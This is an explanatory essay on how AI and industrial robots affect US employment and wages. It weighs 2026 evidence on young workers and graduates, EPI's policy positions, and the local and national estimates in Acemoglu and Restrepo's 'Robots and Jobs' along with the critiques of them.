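The Budget Lab at Yale ran a similar test on AI, comparing changes in the occupational mix during the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with changes after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release, the researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could speed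 up, barely moved. An October 2026 analysis by the lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Computers took decades to change the workforce, so AI's similar start offers little reassurance about the next ten years, especially since AI is improving so quickly.

Unemployment rates also show little sign of mass displacement. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The brief also cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. But unemployment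 by occupation is a poor measure of how newcomers are faring, because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation and so is not counted among unemployed programmers or accountants.

The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help a person do it, which is consistent with AI being the cause.

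Timing is again the main difficulty in attributing the decline to AI. Hiring in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March but before ChatGPT existed. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such explanations, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, according to SIEPR. That weakens the claim that AI hurt young workers from the start, but it makes a later effect more believable, since by 2024 the models were much better and many more companies used them.

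Two papers from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates of the majors most exposed to AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. They found none even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking.

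Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates in general, and losses in a few majors could disappear in the average. A computer science graduate who works in a store also counts as employed, but earns less. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors, which resembles Shierholz's 2019 worry about the quality of the jobs left to displaced workers.

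National totals can hide large job losses among young workers. Suppose that 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations hold 2 percent of all jobs, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 16 percent of those jobs vanished and nothing replaced them, total employment would fall by 0.32 percent, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide. If employers instead hired experienced people for the same occupations, neither total employment nor occupational churn would change, but a whole cohort could still fail to start their careers.

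In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, gave a larger estimate. They calculated that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported for Axios that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

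The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million comes from a comparison with a trend that might have changed anyway. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched it in June 2026 to retrain workers for an AI economy, with money from AI companies and others, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). Even at face value, 1.5 million is about 1 percent of American jobs. That is far from mass joblessness, but it is a lot of people, and neither a low layoff rate nor steady unemployment among experienced workers would reveal them.

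### EPI's position in 2026

Bivens and Zipperer restated EPI's old view, with some additions, in a webinar on May 7, 2026. Notes published by the Economic Policy Institute (2026) describe their level of alarm as "pretty low". They regarded AI as one more technological shock until someone proved otherwise, and said that direct studies of its effect on jobs were fairly neutral. They suspected some companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. They thought American labor institutions were weak, but had been weak before AI.

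They also asked people to say whether they feared higher unemployment overall, a lot of movement between occupations, or displaced workers finding only worse-paid jobs. The distinction is useful because the evidence differs for each. The 2026 data show little sign of higher overall unemployment, while the graduates' falling earnings are at least a warning about worse-paid jobs. None of the three quite describes a young person who never gets a first professional job.

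EPI has changed its advice on how to respond to mass job loss. In 2017 Mishel and Bivens recommended their usual labor policies even for a robot apocalypse. When asked in 2026 what to do if AI caused unprecedented job losses, the panel answered that the gains would go to whoever owned the AI, so "ownership has to be redistributed". This is a better answer because it doesn't depend on people having jobs. The panel also suggested a "token tax" on the use of AI to slow its adoption.

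In October the institute published Mary Beech's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which has detailed proposals for the safety net, the first leg of Shierholz's three-legged stool. It calls for higher unemployment benefits that last longer, wider and more uniform eligibility, and better data to help people while they look for work. Beech urged caution about a separate program for workers displaced by AI. Someone would have to decide who qualified, and Congress would have to keep renewing it. A general program is easier to defend, since it can be almost impossible to prove that AI, rather than high interest rates or a bad manager, caused a particular person to lose a job.

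The proposals fit layoffs better than they fit the pattern in the newest data. American unemployment insurance normally requires a record of past work, so a graduate who has never had a job gets nothing from a larger benefit unless the wider eligibility covers first-time job seekers.

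## Do studies of industrial robots find lost jobs?

Some economists have looked for job losses by comparing areas whose industries use many robots with areas whose industries use few. In the best-known study of this kind, *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found that robots reduced employment and wages in the areas most exposed to them. They also estimated a national loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007. Mishel and Bivens accepted the local result but rejected the national estimate. They were right to distrust it, though some of their objections are better than others.

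### How the study worked

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied only industrial robots, machines that work without a human operator and that factories can reprogram for tasks such as welding, painting or packaging. They left out software, conveyor belts and single-purpose machines such as the storage systems in automated warehouses. The United States had about 0.4 industrial robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. The car industry used far more robots than any other industry.

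Nobody had counted the robots in each part of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead estimated the exposure of each commuting zone, a group of counties that economists treat as one local labor market. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied its share of local employment by the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry, and then added up the results:

exposure = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

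In two invented towns, factories provide 20 percent of the jobs. The first town makes cars, and the car industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers, so the town's exposure is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The second makes clothes, and the clothing industry adds 0.5 robots per thousand workers, so its exposure is 0.1. The comparison is therefore also between factory towns with different industries. In the real data, manufacturing's share of employment explained only about 18 percent of the differences in exposure.

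The figures for robot growth came from European industries, not American ones. An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, and that trouble could itself lead to job losses. If the same industry is also adding robots across Europe, the more likely reason is that robots have improved. European figures were also more practical to use because American figures for each industry began only in 2004.

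Acemoglu and Restrepo then compared changes in employment and wages across 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2007, stopping there to avoid the Great Recession. Their main measure of employment was private-sector jobs as a share of the population. In a zone with average exposure, this employment rate ended up 0.37 percentage points lower than in a zone with no exposure, and wages 0.73 percent lower. The country had added about 0.6 robots per thousand people, and 0.37 points is 3.7 jobs per thousand people, so each robot cost the local area about six jobs:

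3.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.2

Several checks make the local result convincing. From 1970 to 1990, before robots spread, employment in the exposed zones followed the same trend as elsewhere. The result held when Detroit and the seven other most exposed zones were excluded, and after accounting for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the share of routine jobs. Income from sources other than work did not fall in the exposed zones, though it probably would have if those places had simply been in decline.

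The main remaining doubt is whether something else affected the same industries at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged that factories might have installed other labor-saving technology along with the robots, in which case their estimate includes the effects of that technology too. European industries faced some of the same pressures as American ones, such as foreign competition, so the European data reduce this problem but do not remove it.

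The average effect is small, but the losses were very uneven. When Acemoglu and Restrepo related employment directly to their European-based measure, each extra robot per thousand workers went with an employment rate 0.75 points lower. Detroit had the highest exposure, 4.87 robots per thousand workers:

0.75 × 4.87 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

That is ten times the average effect. It is close to the 4.1-point fall in the national prime-age employment rate between 2000 and 2016, although the two rates cover different groups.

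### Why a local estimate is not a national one

Suppose robots eliminate 100 jobs in a town that makes cars. Cars become cheaper, so people elsewhere have more to spend, and a second town of the same size gains 60 jobs. The country has lost 40 jobs, but the gap between the towns is 160. If the second town had gained 100 jobs, the gap would be 200 and the country would have lost none. The gap can also understate the loss. If people in the car town buy less from the second town, which then loses 20 jobs, the gap is 80 but the country has lost 120.

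To get from the gap to the national total, Acemoglu and Restrepo modeled trade between commuting zones. In the model, robots make goods cheaper, which creates jobs elsewhere. The result depends mostly on how much money robots save. If robots save 30 percent relative to human labor, which Acemoglu and Restrepo thought realistic, each robot reduces national employment by 5.6 jobs. If robots save 50 percent, the loss is 4.65 jobs.

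They also made a more cautious estimate, which counted only the jobs lost in the manufacturing industries that used the most robots. They left out the losses in local shops, construction and services, on the assumption that these came from weaker local spending and would not reduce the national total. This gave 3 jobs per robot. The country had added about 120,000 robots:

120,000 × 3 = 360,000 jobs

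120,000 × 5.6 ≈ 670,000 jobs

These losses are equivalent to a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the national employment rate.

### What Mishel and Bivens objected to

In their 2017 Economic Policy Institute report, Mishel and Bivens called the local estimates "high-quality", but they objected to the national estimate and to reporters calling it large. Even the upper figure, about 40,000 jobs lost a year over 17 years, was only about 2 percent of the net jobs the country was adding annually in the years before the report. This objection is sound, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had themselves described the losses so far as limited because there were few robots. But a small total from few robots does not show that each robot eliminates few jobs, and a loss of three to six jobs per robot is considerable.

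Mishel and Bivens also compared robots with Chinese imports. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate, those imports lowered the employment rate in an average zone by about 1 point over 1990–2007, nearly three times the effect of robots. Most of the growth in imports came late. They rose from 0.25 percent of GDP in 1990 to 0.85 percent in 1999 and 2.22 percent in 2007, so about 70 percent of the increase fell in the last eight years:

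Chinese imports, 1999–2007: 1.0 × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.088 points a year

Robots, 1990–2007: 0.37 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.022 points a year

By the study's figures, the annual effect of Chinese imports in those years was thus about four times that of robots. The New York Times had nevertheless presented the study as further evidence that automation was a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade.

The comparison has two weaknesses, however. First, the figures come from different versions of the analysis. Chinese imports had no statistically significant effect in the version that produced the 0.37, and the 1-point figure comes from a version that looked at changes over two ten-year periods. Second, both figures are local estimates. Mishel and Bivens warned against turning the local effect of robots into a national one, but their claim that trade with China had displaced three times as many jobs as robots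 requires the same step for trade. The ratio is still a reasonable guide if the effects of trade and robots spill over between areas in similar ways.

The press paid little attention to the evidence on other technology. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added measures of computer use and total capital to their analysis, these had either no clear effect on employment and wages or a positive one. Mishel and Bivens concluded that automation as a whole had probably been good for working-class Americans, since businesses invest much more in other equipment than in robots.

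That conclusion goes too far, because total investment in computers combines those that replace clerks with those that help engineers. The finding is still evidence against a general fear of technology. It also helps reconcile the robot study with Autor and Salomons's finding that new jobs elsewhere more than replaced the lost ones. They studied productivity growth from every source, and robots could be worse for workers than most other sources of growth.

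The most important objection, and the most technical, concerns the national model's assumptions. Mishel and Bivens argued that the model assumes full employment, so that changes in aggregate demand cannot affect the number of jobs, and competitive labor markets, in which supply and demand alone set wages. They doubted that either assumption held in the United States in 1990 or 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo reported higher unemployment in the exposed zones in their appendix, which should not happen in a market where wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one.

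Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is a little more flexible than this suggests, because the figure they chose for labor supply allows for wages that do not fall easily and for people who leave work for disability or unemployment benefits. But it leaves out aggregate demand, which is a serious omission. If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates because factory workers are losing jobs, the cut creates jobs in every commuting zone, and a comparison between zones cannot detect a gain they all share. The true national loss could be zero, though Mishel and Bivens acknowledged that it could also be larger than the estimate if robots weaken spending and policymakers do nothing.

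Bivens and Zipperer explained the doubts about competitive markets more fully in their later Economic Policy Institute report on AI. Changing jobs is hard for workers, who may have to rearrange child care, commuting and health insurance, so employers can pay them less than a competitive market would. Wages can then fall even if demand for labor does not. Mishel and Bivens gave the example of robots that eliminate mostly union jobs, which could lower pay by weakening workers' bargaining power. This matters a good deal for interpreting the wage losses, but the finding of local job losses still stands.

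Mishel and Bivens were less persuasive when they suggested that the jobs involved in supplying robots were probably in other commuting zones, where the local estimates would miss them. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, so the local estimates already include many of those jobs.

### The revised estimates

The final version of *Robots and Jobs*, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) published in the Journal of Political Economy, has nearly the same local results. Average exposure lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 points and its wages by 0.77 percent. The preferred national estimate, however, fell by about 40 percent:

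| National effect | 2017, preferred | 2017, cautious | 2020, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in employment rate (points) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Fall in wages (%) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Jobs lost per robot | 5.6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Total jobs lost | 670,000 | 360,000 | about 400,000 |

The 2020 total comes from Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*. The total averages fewer than 25,000 jobs a year over 17 years.

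The revision supports Mishel and Bivens's main point. The national estimate depends on a model and changed a lot when the model did, while the local estimates, which come from data, barely moved. The published model counts cheaper goods and the profits from robots as benefits to the rest of the country, since the robots' owners may live anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a net loss, and EPI's critique doesn't show that the loss was zero.

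Acemoglu told SciTechDaily that the study did not support predictions that robots would take all the jobs, but that automation was "a real force to be grappled with".

The projections also fall well short of mass joblessness. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's most aggressive scenario, the number of robots in the world would have quadrupled by 2025. Brown reported that under this scenario, the 2020 estimates imply an American employment rate about 1 percentage point lower after ten years. That would be about 2 million jobs, a serious loss, especially if it fell as heavily on a few regions as the earlier one did.

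### Later years and other countries

In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo also extended the analysis to 2010 and 2014, and described the results as similar. Mishel and Bivens considered the estimates that included the Great Recession notably higher, and thought this showed that robots do more damage when jobs are already scarce. If they are right, this is a good argument for EPI's policy of keeping unemployment low, though the damage would be worst when that policy had failed.

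Evidence from abroad doesn't fully support either side. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared the same industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. So the fall in wages found in the United States does not happen everywhere. Comparing industries can also give a different answer from comparing regions, because a factory's remaining workers may earn more while the people it no longer employs compete for other jobs in town.

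Acemoglu and several co-authors studied French manufacturers. Brown reported that firms that added robots became more productive and profitable, but employment across the industry declined as robot use increased. The firms with robots probably took customers from competitors, which then cut jobs, so data on only the firms that bought robots would not show those losses.

Germany is the most encouraging case. Acemoglu told Pitchfork Economics in 2019 that German companies had adopted robots very rapidly to make up for an aging workforce, while also creating many manufacturing jobs. Germany's experience shows that robots need not shrink a manufacturing workforce. But robots that do the work of retirees don't displace anyone, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of Europe's lead in robots to its faster aging, so European experience may be a poor guide to how the same robots affect workers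 in a younger country.

### The dispute over pay

EPI also denied that automation explains stagnant pay and rising inequality. Industrial robots alone clearly don't explain them. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots accounted for at most 1 percentage point of the 12-point increase in the gap between high and low earners (the 90th and 10th percentiles) from 1990 to 2007.

In a 2022 paper on automation more broadly, they concluded that it explained much of the change in the US wage structure. They used "automation" to mean all kinds of technology that replace workers, including self-checkout machines and call-center systems, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Study*, an MIT News article.

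Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, argued that there had been no basis since the mid-1990s for treating automation as a significant cause of low pay or inequality. He blamed employers' growing power over both blue-collar and white-collar workers. A longer version of the argument, the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, has the most useful numbers. These are average yearly increases in log points, each roughly 1 percent:

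| | 1979–2000 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the 95th percentile and the median | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Extra pay for a college degree | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The extra pay for a degree almost stopped rising after 2000, while the pay gap at the top grew faster than before. If technology were widening that gap by making graduates more valuable, the extra pay should have kept rising. This is strong evidence against the theory that technology favors the educated, which Schmitt, Shierholz and Mishel also disputed in their 2013 paper.

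It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose theory is that workers lose ground when machines take over their tasks. That could happen to a machinist or a bookkeeper without making a college degree more valuable. Mishel's argument that automation slowed while inequality kept growing applies to both theories. So does his objection that neither education nor occupation explains the enormous gains of the top 1 percent.

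### Where Acemoglu and EPI parted

In separate interviews on Pitchfork Economics, Shierholz and Acemoglu agreed about more than their papers suggest. Both thought that power affects who gains from technology, and that rising inequality resulted from choices a country could have made differently. Acemoglu also agreed with EPI that productivity growth had been disappointing, and complained that enthusiasts for Silicon Valley avoided the subject.

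EPI took slow productivity growth as a sign that there was little automation, while Acemoglu thought it showed that companies were automating in the wrong way. He said that for about four decades after the Second World War, new kinds of work appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. From the 1980s automation continued, especially in manufacturing, but few new tasks emerged to make up for it. Earlier in 2019, in Axios' *The problem with automation*, he had given the assembly line as an example of the older pattern. It eliminated some jobs but created others for line workers, engineers, machinists and financiers.

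EPI is more convincing on the amount of automation, because even so-so automation should raise output per hour if there is enough of it. But Acemoglu explains better why a modest amount could still hurt. If displaced workers have no new tasks to move into, they compete for existing jobs. He told Brown that displaced factory workers in the industrial heartland take jobs from lower-paid workers, and that local shops and services then lose business.

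The sharpest disagreement was about unions. Acemoglu thought their decline explained only a small part of what had gone wrong since the 1980s. He also blamed the government for no longer leading the development of new technology, technology companies for building their businesses around removing workers, and corporations for caring only about their shareholders. He thought workers would be no better off if unions had kept their 1970s strength but these other changes had still happened. His research across countries suggested that companies automate faster where unions push wages up.

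This seriously challenges EPI's remedy but doesn't refute it. Mishel and Bivens thought productivity growth was too low, so they might welcome faster automation if displaced workers could find good jobs. Acemoglu himself praised unions in Germany and Sweden, which protect workers while cooperating with companies' long-term plans. He contrasted them with unions in Italy and Greece, whose conflicts with employers encourage companies to replace workers.

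Shierholz's example of unionized warehouse workers refusing smartwatches also implies that workers should have a say in how employers use technology. Acemoglu wanted the government to have a say too, by helping direct innovation toward technology that creates work for people. In their Economic Policy Institute report on AI, Bivens and Zipperer supported union contracts with rules about AI, but thought national policymakers should strengthen workers' bargaining power and not try to manage how particular workplaces use AI.
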